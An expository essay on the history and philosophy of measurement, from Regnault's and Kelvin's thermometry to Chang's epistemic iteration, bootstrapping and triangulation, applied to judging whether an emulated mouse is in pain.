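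Experimenters discovered that water doesn't always boil at 100 °C by using thermometers whose makers had assumed that it does. The University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* suggests that some recognisable class of boiling must have been steady enough to mark thermometers by. That is all the procedure requires. A maker who always uses ordinary water in a metal pot gets nearly the same mark each time, and with that mark he can find out that airless water in a glass flask behaves differently. He can keep using his thermometer after giving up the general rule that water boils at 100 °C.

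### Choosing between liquids

Two fixed points and a ruler were enough to make a numerical thermometer, but they did not determine which liquid to use. De Luc tried to settle this by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he reasoned should give a temperature halfway between the two. His scale had 80 degrees between the fixed points, so a correct thermometer should read 40 in the mixture. Mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. After testing other proportions, he found mercury the closest and declared that nature had given us this mineral for making thermometers.

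His test assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. The English chemist John Dalton pointed out that mixing water was of little use until somebody had established this. Nobody could establish it without a reliable thermometer.

Theory didn't help much either. Most theorists of the time thought of heat as a fluid called caloric, but they disagreed about how it behaved, and their theories favoured different thermometers. Dalton's version implied that De Luc's mixtures were hotter than he had calculated, while the French mineralogist René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. Pierre-Simon Laplace used his own version to derive that air expands evenly with temperature. We now know that this is very nearly true, but his derivation relied on forces between particles of caloric, which don't exist.

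### Regnault's comparability test

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type, built differently, agreed with each other, without first settling which type was true. If mercury thermometers give the true temperature, the sort of glass holding the mercury shouldn't matter. If two of them disagree in the same bath, the principle of single value implies that at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the bath's temperature. Chang calls the requirement that such thermometers agree "comparability".

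Mercury failed. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made of four kinds of glass with an air thermometer, which measures the pressure of enclosed air:

| Air thermometer (°C) | 100 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury in crystal | 100.00 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
| Mercury in ordinary glass | 100.00 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Mercury in green glass | 100.00 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
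| Mercury in Swedish glass | 100.00 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

The top row only identifies the bath. The evidence against mercury thermometers is in the other four rows, which disagree by as much as 6.5 degrees in the last column. Regnault then tested air thermometers in the same way. He filled one with air at ordinary density and another with air about three quarters as dense. At the highest temperature he tried, they read 339.68 and 339.39 °C, a difference of 0.29 degrees. Part of the explanation is that glass also expands, and different glasses expand by different amounts. Air expands about twenty times as much as mercury, so the glass matters much less. Regnault didn't need this explanation to trust the result, and he announced that he would use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

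His test assumed much less than De Luc's, so critics had fewer assumptions to dispute. He needed the principle of single value and some confidence that his two instruments were in equally hot surroundings, but he didn't need to assume anything about caloric or how much heat water absorbs.

But a thermometer can be comparable and still be wrong. If a maker produced a hundred water thermometers to one design, they would all read 5 where mercury read 25, and their agreement would show only that he had built them consistently. Regnault guarded against this by varying the design, but he couldn't vary everything. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, emphasises that there is always another feature to change, so an experimenter has to use trained judgement to decide when the agreement is good enough to build on.

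Regnault was also fortunate. When he compared his air thermometer with one containing a sulphurous gas, their readings diverged, by nearly 3 degrees at about 320 °C. If thermometers filled with the second gas had agreed among themselves as well as the air thermometers did, both types would have passed despite contradicting each other, and comparability alone could not have decided between them. Every type could also have failed. The NYU notes quote Chang's admission that a test with so few assumptions gives more assurance when it produces a result but isn't guaranteed to produce one.

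Regnault had to know the temperature of his air thermometer's thin connecting tubes to correct for the air in them. He measured it with mercury thermometers, the type he was discrediting. But the tubes held so little air that even a sizeable error in their temperature barely changed the final reading. They were also near room temperature, where mercury and air thermometers agree closely. He could therefore use a flawed instrument to help build a better one.

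### Kelvin's absolute temperature

Regnault's air thermometer was consistent, but its scale still depended on the behaviour of air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. In 1848 he based one on the theory of Sadi Carnot, a French engineer who had analysed an ideal heat engine, one without friction or wasted heat. Carnot had shown that the engine's efficiency depends only on the temperatures of the hot body it draws heat from and the cold body it releases heat to. Thomson proposed to define degrees so that a unit of heat falling through any one of them would do the same amount of work.

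He soon had to revise this. Carnot had assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes through a mill, whereas James Joule's experiments persuaded Thomson that an engine turns some of its heat into work. In 1854 he gave a new definition:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

where Q₁ is the heat that an ideal engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ the heat that it gives out at temperature T₂. If it takes in 400 units and gives out 300, the two absolute temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3.

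Nobody can build an ideal engine, so nobody could measure the temperature of a bath from the definition alone. Thomson turned to gases. Under his definition, an ideal-gas thermometer would read the absolute temperature exactly, provided that the gas turns all the heat it absorbs into work when it expands at constant temperature. Real gases depart from this slightly, and Joule and Thomson measured the departure by forcing gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the temperature it went in, but most real gases come out a little cooler. They used the amount of cooling to calculate that an air thermometer differed from the absolute scale by less than 0.05 degrees anywhere between 0 and 100 °C, and by about 0.4 degrees at 300 °C.

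They had measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so they were using uncorrected readings to work out the correction. A simpler loop, which Chang takes from Daniel Fahrenheit, shows why this can work. Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the mixing vessel affected the result unless it was already at that temperature. He could start with a guess, measure the mixture, warm or cool the vessel to the measured temperature, and begin again. Suppose the right answer is 40 degrees and the vessel has a tenth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 50, the mixture comes to 41. If it starts at 41, the mixture comes to 40.1, and at the next attempt to 40.01. The error shrinks tenfold each round, even though every round starts from a wrong temperature.

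The physicist Hugh Callendar and the chemist Henri Louis Le Chatelier treated the gas thermometer in the same way in 1887. According to the NYU notes, they wrote the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant and φ a small number that expresses how far the gas is from ideal. Joule and Thomson's experiments gave

φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³

where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. To find T one needs φ, and to find φ one needs T. One therefore puts the uncorrected air reading into the second formula, uses the resulting φ to correct the thermometer, and repeats with the corrected reading.

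The circularity introduces very little error at 300 °C and standard pressure, where φ is about 0.00013. If the input temperature is wrong by 0.4 degrees, φ changes by only about a fifth of one per cent, and the resulting temperature changes by less than a thousandth of a degree. A second round of correction would therefore make little difference. Chang insists that physicists could not assume this in advance. Strictly, they had to show for each gas that successive corrections get smaller, and that thermometers with different gases end up at the same temperature. Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction.

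The kelvin, the modern unit of temperature, has since moved even further from its origins. Physicists now define it by fixing the value of a constant of nature, without reference to boiling water or air.

### Beyond the range of the thermometer

Extending a standard to new conditions is riskier than refining it in familiar ones. In the winters after 1733, the explorer Johann Gmelin recorded −120 °F in Siberia with a mercury thermometer. He was confident that the instrument, unlike the senses, was not subject to illusion. But the mercury had frozen, which made it shrink, and nothing on the scale showed that the readings no longer tracked temperature as they had in St Petersburg. It took until 1837 for the French physicist Claude Pouillet to support a figure for mercury's freezing point with several methods. An electrical thermometer that he had checked against an air thermometer gave −40.5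 °C, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of it.

The English potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the temperature of his kilns, which were hot enough to destroy any mercury thermometer. In 1782 he described an instrument that measured how much small standard pieces of clay shrank when fired, which seemed to depend only on how hot the kiln had been. His zero was the temperature at which objects glow visibly red in daylight. To convert his degrees to Fahrenheit, he compared the expansion of a piece of silver with that of mercury at lower temperatures and with the shrinkage of his clay at higher ones. He concluded that his zero was 1,077 °F and that each of his degrees equaled 130 Fahrenheit degrees.

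His results were far too high. He put the melting point of silver at 4,717 °F (the modern value is about 1,760 °F) and that of cast iron at 17,977 °F, which is hotter than the surface of the sun. Others also had trouble reproducing his clay. A later conversion, which put red heat at 517 °F and made his degree worth about 62.5 °F, gave 1,893 °F for silver, much closer to the modern value. So much of the error came from the silver that connected the two scales. But cast iron still came out at 8,696 °F, about four times too high, which suggests that the clay was also at fault.

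Wedgwood's contemporaries did not have the modern values, and the NYU notes describe the weaknesses of the methods they used instead. Some experimenters dropped a hot object into ice and measured how much melted, which gave the right temperature only if the object released the same heat for every degree it cooled. Others measured how far a platinum bar had expanded, assuming that platinum expands evenly, or timed how long an object took to cool, assuming that they knew the law of cooling. Air thermometers made of gold or platinum could survive the heat, but nobody had a good argument for using air until Regnault, and he tested it only to about 340 °C. Chang concludes that each of these standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

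The rival figures for the melting point of silver agreed only roughly, running from 1,000 to 2,233 °F, with most between about 1,680 and 1,900. This was enough to justify rejecting the clay's figure of 4,717, because it would have been a remarkable accident if melting ice, expanding metal and expanding air had all been wrong by similar amounts in the same direction while the clay alone was right. Physicists had to wait for better instruments to decide between 1,700 and 1,900, since the agreement was too rough to settle that.

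### Enrichment, self-correction and why the method worked

Chang defines epistemic iteration as a process in which people create successive stages of knowledge, each building on the one before, to better achieve their epistemic goals. They first accept an existing standard because they need a starting point, though they may well suspect it is faulty. They use it to investigate, then improve it based on what they find. Chang judges improvement by gains in virtues such as precision, consistency and scope, not by closeness to the truth, since nobody can tell how close they are.

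He distinguishes two kinds of progress that can result. One of them, enrichment, adds to the old standard while leaving it in place. He illustrates this with a place called Bridge Street Bridge, whose odd name has a historical explanation. A town with one bridge named a street after it. When the town had built more bridges and needed to tell them apart, it named the first one after the street. Makers enriched thermometry in this way when they added numbers to what had been only an ordering of hotter and colder, and Pouillet did so when he extended the scale downwards.

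Self-correction changes the old standard itself. Chang's example is his scratched glasses, which he has to wear to see the scratches. In the same way, people used thermoscopes to correct judgments of temperature made by touch, and Joule and Thomson used thermometers to find errors in thermometers.

Iteration can also fail. Chang told The HPS Podcast that some starting points lead to dead ends, and he gave alchemy as an example. Several things helped thermometry to avoid that fate:

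- The first standard was crude but roughly right. Hands are poor judges of lukewarm water, but they don't confuse fire with snow.
- Each new standard overlapped with an older one in conditions where both worked. Wedgwood's overlap was a single piece of silver, and he went badly wrong.
- Experimenters could put several instruments in the same bath and had good reason to expect one temperature, an expectation that is harder to defend for feelings. Without it, Regnault's disagreements would not have counted against mercury.
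- They could change one part of an instrument at a time, such as the glass or the density of the air, and try again as often as they liked.
- The world supplied regularities that nobody had arranged. Water normally contains air, air normally contains dust, and gases with very different chemistry expand almost alike.
- An error in the old standard produced a much smaller error in the new one. This is why Regnault could use mercury in his connecting tubes, and why the calculation of φ settles down almost at once.
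- The favourite could lose. Mercury had De Luc's mixtures and decades of use behind it, and physicists still gave it up as their standard for high temperatures when the readings from different glasses disagreed.

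## Coherentism and bootstrapping: when mutual support counts as evidence

No one has ever owned a thermometer whose accuracy was beyond doubt. Makers checked each new thermometer against older ones that they had reason to suspect. The keepers of the emulated mouse hope to do something similar. They would use the emulation's fidelity to support reading its grimace as a sign of pain, and use the grimace to support the claim of fidelity. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether beliefs can justify one another in this way.

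### Foundations, webs and consistent fictions

Foundationalists hold that justification starts from beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates their motive with Lucy, who believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam. Her reasons are further beliefs, such as that she has prepared well, and those need reasons too. Unless the series stops somewhere, she seems never to have a reason at all. René Descartes wanted it to stop at self-evident truths, and some empiricists at what the senses present. But beliefs secure enough to end the series tend to be uninformative. Someone scoring a mouse's pain can hardly doubt that she seems to see its eyes narrowed, but nothing about its pain follows from that.

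Coherentists give no belief this special position. They hold that a belief is justified when it belongs to a system whose members support one another, though they don't recommend defending A by citing B and then B by citing A. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that justification belongs first to the system as a whole, and to single beliefs only because they are part of it. C. I. Lewis had earlier defined such support to mean that each member of the set becomes more probable if the rest are true. Suppose John was near a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these facts follows from the other two, but each is more probable given the others.

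A consistent work of fiction also meets Lewis's definition, and for any coherent system there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. Two laboratories could disagree about the still-faced mouse, each without contradicting itself. One holds that the emulation is faithful and that mice in this kind of pain grimace, so the mouse is comfortable. The other holds that the model reproduces the pain but lacks the path to the facial muscles, so the mouse is suffering even though its face is still.

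Botanists once faced much the same problem. *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology* (Kendler, 2009) describes how the Italian botanist Cesalpino classified plants by their fruits, while others started from flowers or patterns of growth. Each principle, applied consistently, produced an orderly system that disagreed with the others, so consistency gave no grounds for choosing between them.

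Most coherentists reply by giving beliefs close to observation a little credibility of their own. Philosophers often classify this view as weak foundationalism. Coherence can then strengthen evidence but not create it. If this is right, the mouse's keepers need some evidence of fidelity that doesn't come from the grimace, and some evidence for the grimace that doesn't come from the emulation. They have some of each, from comparisons of neural firing and from the painkiller experiments on living mice.

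### Chang's progressive coherentism

Chang thinks coherentism is more useful as an account of progress than of justification. On his progressive coherentism, people can accept an existing system without first proving it, but they must ask whether a proposed change serves their aims better. The NYU notes list features that philosophers have counted as such aims, including consistency, scope, simplicity and the power to predict unknown phenomena. *Epistemic loops and measurement realism* (Isaac 2019) reports that in thermometry, a new practice counted as an advance if it made readings more consistent and more precise. Closeness to the truth is not among Chang's criteria, and Isaac quotes him as saying, "Truth, in the sense of correspondence to reality, is beyond our reach".

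Scientists still can't agree on whatever they like. Chang compares the fixed points of thermometry to seedless watermelons, which people can create only because nature allows it. *From the philosophy of measurement to the philosophy of classification* (Papale, 2024) gives a similar example from the philosopher Eran Tal. Official world time is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, and the clocks that have kept best to the average get the most weight. Timekeepers could apply the same calculation to human pulses, but they would have to correct for errors of at least a few hours a month, instead of a few nanoseconds, because people's hearts don't beat steadily enough.

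A more serious worry is that the process may fail if it starts in the wrong place. The NYU notes compare epistemic iteration with Newton's method, which finds where a curve crosses zero by repeatedly improving a guess. It often works very quickly, but from a bad first guess it may never settle on an answer. Kendler, a psychiatrist, wants his profession to revise its diagnoses by epistemic iteration, and writes that the process can reach the real solution from any starting point as long as every revision is an improvement. He largely retracts this in a footnote, saying that iteration won't fix the present diagnoses if they are radically wrong. Iteration also requires psychiatrists to agree on what counts as an improvement. Otherwise each school that gains control will rewrite the diagnostic manual to fit its own views.

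Even agreed criteria can protect a poor initial measure. Thompson (2023) argues in *Path-Dependence in Measurement* that questionnaires about racial discrimination concentrate on how individuals treat people and neglect institutions, and that the usual ways of refining and validating questionnaires make it hard for a better one to replace them. The same could happen in pain research. If researchers accepted a new sign of pain only when it rose and fell with the grimace score, a sign that detected the pain of a brief tail clip, at which mice don't grimace, would look faulty.

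Chang's more recent work judges activities by their "operational coherence". In *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, Dewulf (2026) criticizes Chang for being vague about what limits people's judgments of their own success. One of Chang's safeguards is that people must not deceive themselves. That is sound advice for a laboratory that has spent years on an emulation and wants it to be faithful, but it isn't a procedure the laboratory can follow.

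### Isaac's fixed points

Isaac accepts Chang's history of measurement but thinks Chang gives up on truth too early. He argues that when procedures that rely on different theories converge on one number with increasing precision, they reveal something about the world that doesn't depend on anyone's aims.

His main example is Avogadro's number, N_A, the number of particles in a mole, which is the quantity of a substance that chemists use as a standard (12 grams, in the case of carbon). In the early twentieth century the French physicist Jean Perrin worked it out from Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains suspended in a liquid, using a theory of Einstein's. The American physicist Robert Millikan used oil drops instead. He measured the electric charge *e* on a single electron from the way charged drops moved through air, and divided it into the Faraday constant *F*, the charge on a mole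 of electrons:

N_A = F / e = 96,485 coulombs / (1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) ≈ 6.02 × 10²³

Millikan needed a theory of how spheres move through a viscous fluid. Perrin used Brownian motion as evidence, but for Millikan it was a nuisance that disturbed the drops. Other physicists obtained similar values for Avogadro's number from the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky.

All these methods presuppose that matter consists of particles, so Isaac doesn't count their agreement as this special kind of evidence that particles exist. But none of them presupposes how many particles are in a mole. The first determinations gave that number to two or three significant figures, and different methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude. Millikan had it to four figures by 1911, and physicists had it to more than nine by 2014.

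Isaac's claim that nature has to cooperate depends on the structure of numbers. The distance between 6.0 and 6.8 is fixed before any measurement. If two methods give those values, physicists can't reconcile them by redefining a word. They have to find an error or discover that the methods measure different things. Isaac concludes that successful measurements represent fixed points, stable features of the world that we know by their numerical distances from each other. Theories of heat may change again, but he expects the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen to stay as far apart as they are.

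Isaac calls such convergence "incontrovertible evidence" of fixed points, which is too strong a claim for any particular measured value. Millikan's best-known value for *e*, from 1913, was about 0.6 per cent too low because he had used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Physicists didn't find the error through the precision of his measurements, but in the 1930s, when X-ray measurements gave a different value. Convergence between different methods is therefore the more important part of Isaac's argument, and it becomes persuasive when people have had the time and the means to find disagreements.

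The argument also doesn't establish what a fixed point represents. Isaac allows that any description of one in words could be wrong. If several measures of a mouse's pain converged on one number, they would be tracking something stable, but it might be the strength of nociception rather than of distress.

### Indicators that only rank or classify

Isaac excludes procedures that only categorize or order things, because people can rescue a classification by moving its boundaries. When biologists found that guinea pigs differ from typical rodents in some ways, they could widen the category of rodents to include them or narrow it to leave them out, and either choice was consistent with the old concept.

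The mouse grimace scale's numbers don't have the structure that Isaac needs. Suppose that one mouse gets 1 for all five facial changes and another gets the highest grade, 2, for two of them and 0 for the rest. Their averages are 1.0 and 0.8, so the first seems to be in more pain. But nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 0 to 1. If the makers of the scale had scored the highest grade as 3, the same faces would average 1.0 and 1.2, and the second mouse would seem to be in more pain.

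Categories may also reflect the history of the people who made them. Kendler imagines rerunning human history a thousand times. He expects chemists to arrive at the periodic table nearly every time, but questions how often psychiatrists would arrive at anything like dysthymia (a long-lasting low mood) or narcissistic personality disorder. Nobody knows whether the category of distress would reappear as reliably as the periodic table or depends more on history, as these diagnoses may.

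Part of Isaac's argument survives if researchers fix their categories before they look. Once somebody had limited the grimace scale to pain of moderate duration, other researchers could find that range wrong, as Akintola's team did with lasting nerve pain. That is a reply to a sceptic who says the limit moves the boundary so that failures outside it don't count. Rankings can fail too. Five injuries can be ranked in 120 different orders, so two indicators chosen in advance would be unlikely to rank all five identically unless something connected them. Neither kind of test provides the steady gain in decimal places that made Avogadro's number so convincing.

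Convergence can support an emulation's fidelity more strongly than it can support a sign of distress, at least where fidelity concerns measurable activity, because firing rates and voltages are real numerical scales. In a case Isaac mentions, nineteenth-century researchers had people match colours to work out how sensitive the eye's receptors are to each wavelength of light. Twentieth-century researchers measured nerve firing in the retinas of animals such as cows and got closely matching curves. An emulation of a retina could be tested against both sets of results.

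The evidence from animals still has to apply to software. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, discusses the worry that a new procedure may agree with an old one wherever both work but go wrong where only the new one can be used. His answer for high-pressure physics relies on dimensional analysis, which uses the relations between physical units such as metres and seconds. A grimace score has no units, so the emulated mouse's keepers can't use this answer.

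### When a hypothesis may help to test itself

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour gave a more exact account of when support that looks circular is legitimate. Scientists often have to use a hypothesis to calculate the evidence they cite for it. Glymour called this bootstrapping and allowed it provided other possible data would have counted against the hypothesis.

Take the hypothesis that a spring stretches in proportion to the load on it:

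load = k × stretch

To find the unknown *k* for this spring, an experimenter hangs 100 grams on it, and it stretches by 2 centimetres. Assuming the hypothesis, she calculates that *k* is 50 grams per centimetre. This first weighing doesn't support the hypothesis, because any stretch would have given some value of *k*. But now she can predict that 250 grams will stretch the spring by 5 centimetres. If it does, the hypothesis gains support, even though she assumed it to find *k*. If the spring stretches by 6.5 centimetres and the weights are right, the hypothesis is false.

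Shiu's team used the firing rate of a single motor neuron to set W, the one constant in their model of the fly's brain, so that rate could not also count as evidence for the model. The evidence came from the model's 164 predictions, which counted because they could have been wrong, and about fifteen were.

The same claim can be testable within one theory and merely assumed within another. Rosenkrantz, in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*, explains Glymour's example of the hypothesis that planets further from the centre of their motion take longer to go round it. Copernican astronomers could calculate the relative sizes of the orbits from the planets' positions in the sky. Venus strays further from the sun than Mercury does, so its orbit must be larger, and the hypothesis implies that it takes longer to complete. It does, but the opposite result would have been a counterexample. Ptolemy's followers,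 who put the earth at the centre, had no way to calculate the distances. They used the hypothesis to decide the order of the planets, so they could never have found a planet out of order. Researchers who estimate an emulated mouse's pain from its grimace likewise assume that the two are linked, so they can't cite the match between them as evidence.

Rosenkrantz thinks that Glymour's condition follows from ordinary probability theory. Evidence *e* supports hypothesis *h*, given background theory *T*, if

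P(e | T) < P(e | h, T)

which means that the evidence is more probable if we add the hypothesis than if we rely on the background theory alone. An outcome that was certain anyway can't become more probable, so it supports nothing. (Glymour still thought that probability theory lets in too much as evidence.)

This version also shows why a correct prediction supports an adjustable model less strongly. Ptolemy's theory placed the centre of Venus's small circle somewhere on the line from the earth to the sun but didn't settle where, which left three broad arrangements open. The Copernican theory allowed only one of them, and telescopes confirmed that one. If the three were equally likely under Ptolemy's theory, the observation favours Copernicus by three to one. Correct behaviour is likewise weak evidence for an emulation with thousands of adjustable parameters, because modellers could have fitted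 it to almost any behaviour.

According to *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative*, Glymour's original account let evidence confirm a hypothesis relative to that hypothesis alone, which others later called "macho-bootstrapping", and critics objected. David Christensen produced further counterexamples, and *Toward A Defensible Bootstrapping* (1995) answers them with an extra condition based on Glymour's remarks about variety of evidence. Variety matters because errors can compensate for each other. If an emulation's pain pathway were half as strong as it should be and its facial muscles twice as responsive as they should be, it could still produce a normal grimace. Researchers would discover these errors only by testing the muscles separately.

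### The gauge that certifies itself

Philosophers of knowledge also use "bootstrapping" for a faulty kind of reasoning. In Jonathan Vogel's 2000 example, a driver called Roxanne has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "half", so she concludes that the tank is half full and that the gauge was right again. After a few weeks she has an unbroken record of success and infers that the gauge is reliable. The gauge happens to be reliable, but she has learned nothing about its reliability by reasoning this way.

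Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Since Roxanne's eyes and gauge are both reliable, every step seems justified under the theory. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which people can learn from a source before they have reason to think it reliable.

It is surprisingly hard to say what Roxanne did wrong. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, doubts that circularity alone is the fault, since part of our reason for trusting our eyes is what we have seen in the past. Nor does it help much to say that she needed an independent check, such as a dipstick, until somebody explains what makes a check independent. He suggests that her investigation could not come out negative. An inquiry into a claim *p* is "no-lose", in his terms, if

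1. the investigator has no justification for *p* beforehand;
2. she knows beforehand that the inquiry won't justify her in believing that *p* is false;
3. she knows beforehand that if *p* is true, the inquiry will justify her in believing it.

Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of knowledge allows such an inquiry, except in a few cases such as memory loss. He connects this idea with Karl Popper's view that a theory is testable only if some observation could refute it.

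Whether a test is fair depends on what the investigator knows in advance. Someone who drills where there is oil is certain to find it, but her drilling is still a fair test because she doesn't know the oil is there. A modeller who has already adjusted an emulation until it grimaces knows what the next run will look like, so that run is not a fair test.

Titelbaum's second example is closer to the problem of emulated people. A king has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumour is true, and to invent convincing ones if it isn't. Every story the jester tells is true, but the king has no more reason to believe the rumour than before, because he would have heard equally convincing stories in either case. A company that trained a talking model on a patient's descriptions of her pain, and then asked the model whether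 it was in pain, would be in the king's position.

### Naming the losing result in advance

Glymour's condition and Titelbaum's diagnosis lead to the same practical rule. Before researchers run a joint check on an emulation and an indicator, they should name a result that would lower their confidence in one or the other, and they must regard that result as a real possibility. They should also write down which excuses for a failed prediction they would accept, since Duhem's problem means that the failure can always be blamed on something else.

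Suppose another laboratory has an emulated mouse that does grimace after the simulated acid. The modellers fitted it only to recordings from uninjured mice. Living mice with damage to the front of the insula stop grimacing, so the modellers predict that silencing the same region in the emulation will return its grimace score to the level before the injection. They announce that if the score hardly changes, they will conclude that the emulation produces its grimace by a different route from a living mouse, and will stop treating the grimace as a sign of pain. Before the test, they confirm that the pain-sensing nerves fire at realistic rates and that the facial muscles respond normally, so they can't blame either if the prediction fails.

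An emulation could easily fail this check. If somebody had attached a ready-made grimacing program to its pain-sensing nerves, its face would keep grimacing even with the insula silent. A good result would support the claim that the emulation's grimace depends on the insula as a living mouse's does, but not the claim that the emulation feels anything.

Work on an emulation can also lead to evidence against the indicator. If a mouse emulation that had passed many other tests kept grimacing under a simulated general anaesthetic, its makers could check whether anaesthetised living mice grimace too. If they did, that would suggest that the grimace is partly a reflex, and would lower confidence in it as a sign of distress in any mouse.

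Now consider a laboratory that watches for both a grimace and a rise in simulated stress hormone. Its staff have an interpretation ready for every outcome:

| Grimace | Stress hormone | The staff's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Rises | The emulation is faithful and in pain |
| Yes | Unchanged | The emulation is faithful, but the pain was too brief to affect the hormone |
| No | Rises | The emulation is faithful, but the mouse is hiding its pain, as prey animals do |
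| No | Unchanged | The emulation is faithful, and the acid didn't hurt |

Each interpretation is plausible by itself, and a living mouse might give grounds for any of them. But the staff know before they start that they will call the emulation faithful, just as Roxanne knows she will call her gauge correct. However often they repeat the experiment, they gain no evidence that the emulation is faithful.

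They can repair the check by first ruling out the excuses. They could simulate a full thirty minutes, which would rule out pain too brief to raise the hormone, provided living mice show the rise within that time. They could confirm that the simulated nerves respond to acid as real ones do. They could also give the same dose to living mice of the same strain under the same conditions, to see whether they hide their pain. If the living mice reliably grimaced and showed the hormone rise, the lower three rows would all count against the emulation.

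Passing a test isn't always strong evidence, though, even when failure was possible. Researchers who predict that the face will stay still during a tail clip could be wrong, but even a model with no pain pathway would produce that result. Rosenkrantz describes a stringent test as one that a false hypothesis would probably fail, so the researchers should also ask how often a bad emulation would give the result they hope for.

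## Triangulation: how much agreement between weak checks adds

Researchers are more likely to have several weak checks, each of which a bad emulation might pass by luck, than one of the rare tests that it would almost certainly fail. Triangulation, also called robustness, means supporting one conclusion by several methods with different sources of error. Physicists used triangulation to reject Wedgwood's figure for the melting point of silver, which several rough methods contradicted. How much agreement adds depends on how the checks can go wrong, and sometimes one more agreeing result should reduce confidence.

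### Chains, cables and coincidences

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, compared two ways of supporting a conclusion. In serial reasoning each step depends on the one before, so they all have to be right. If each of *m* steps has a probability p₀ of being wrong, independently of the others, the whole argument succeeds with probability

(1 − p₀)^m

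Ten steps that are each 90 per cent safe succeed together only about 35 per cent of the time. In parallel reasoning there are *m* separate routes to the same conclusion, and one good route is enough. The probability that they all fail is

p₀^m

Ten independent routes that each fail half the time would all fail together about once in a thousand. Wimsatt quotes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wanted reasoning to resemble a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. Wimsatt adds that a long chain of argument is usually weaker than its weakest link, because the other links may fail too.

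The second formula makes weak checks look better than they are, because a check on an emulation can come out positive without having worked, and nobody can tell from the result alone. By contrast, one valid proof establishes a theorem, however many other attempts fail. Wimsatt also warns of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly presume their methods are independent.

Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book, explains why agreement can nevertheless be so persuasive. Blood platelets show small dark dots under an electron microscope, which might be real or produced by the instrument. Biologists found dots in the same places when they viewed the same platelets with a fluorescence microscope. One instrument passes electrons through the specimen and the other collects light the specimen emits, so they have almost no physics in common. Hacking thought it would be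 an absurd coincidence if such different processes kept producing the same false pattern.

Hacking's argument works only if the instruments differ in the ways that could mislead. He mentions that microscopists were still debating in the 1860s whether the globules they saw in living material were real. The globules were artefacts of the microscope, and a hundred more observers with similar lenses would probably have seen them too.

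### Conditional independence

Two checks are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, the result of one tells us nothing further about the result of the other. For a hypothesis H and positive results E₁ and E₂, this means

P(E₂ | H, E₁) = P(E₂ | H)

and the same when H is false. The results can still be correlated as long as we don't know whether H is true. Two good thermometers in a room rise and fall together because both respond to the room's temperature. They are conditionally independent if, at any given temperature, an error in one is no guide to the error in the other.

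Suppose that each check on an emulation comes out positive with probability 0.7 if the emulation is faithful and 0.3 if it isn't. A positive result is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as probable if the emulation is faithful as if it isn't. This number is the result's likelihood ratio. If the checks are independent given whether the emulation is faithful, their likelihood ratios multiply. Starting from a probability of 0.5 that the emulation is faithful, one positive result raises the probability to 0.70, two raise it to 0.84 and three to 0.93.

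### When further agreement counts against the hypothesis

Now suppose that all the checks rely on one assumption, which has a 0.3 chance of being false, and that if it is false every check comes out positive whatever the emulation is like. The likelihood ratio for *n* positive results in a row becomes

(0.7 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.3)

The 0.3 added to the numerator and denominator represents the case where the assumption is false. As *n* grows, the other terms shrink towards zero, so the ratio tends to 1.

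| Positive results in a row | Probability of fidelity, independent checks | Likelihood ratio, shared assumption | Probability of fidelity, shared assumption | Probability that the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.77 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 1.53 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 1.07 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The second positive result slightly raises the probability that the emulation is faithful, but the third slightly lowers it. After two positives, a third is more probable if the emulation is unfaithful (0.88) than if it is faithful (0.84). Working checks would rarely pass an unfaithful emulation twice, so if the emulation is unfaithful, the assumption has probably failed, in which case the third check will be positive. A faithful emulation could easily have passed two working checks, and a third working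 check would fail it three times in ten.

A negative result can therefore raise the probability of fidelity. In this example it can occur only if the assumption is true, so two positives and one negative bring the probability to 0.70, whereas positives alone never bring it above 0.64.

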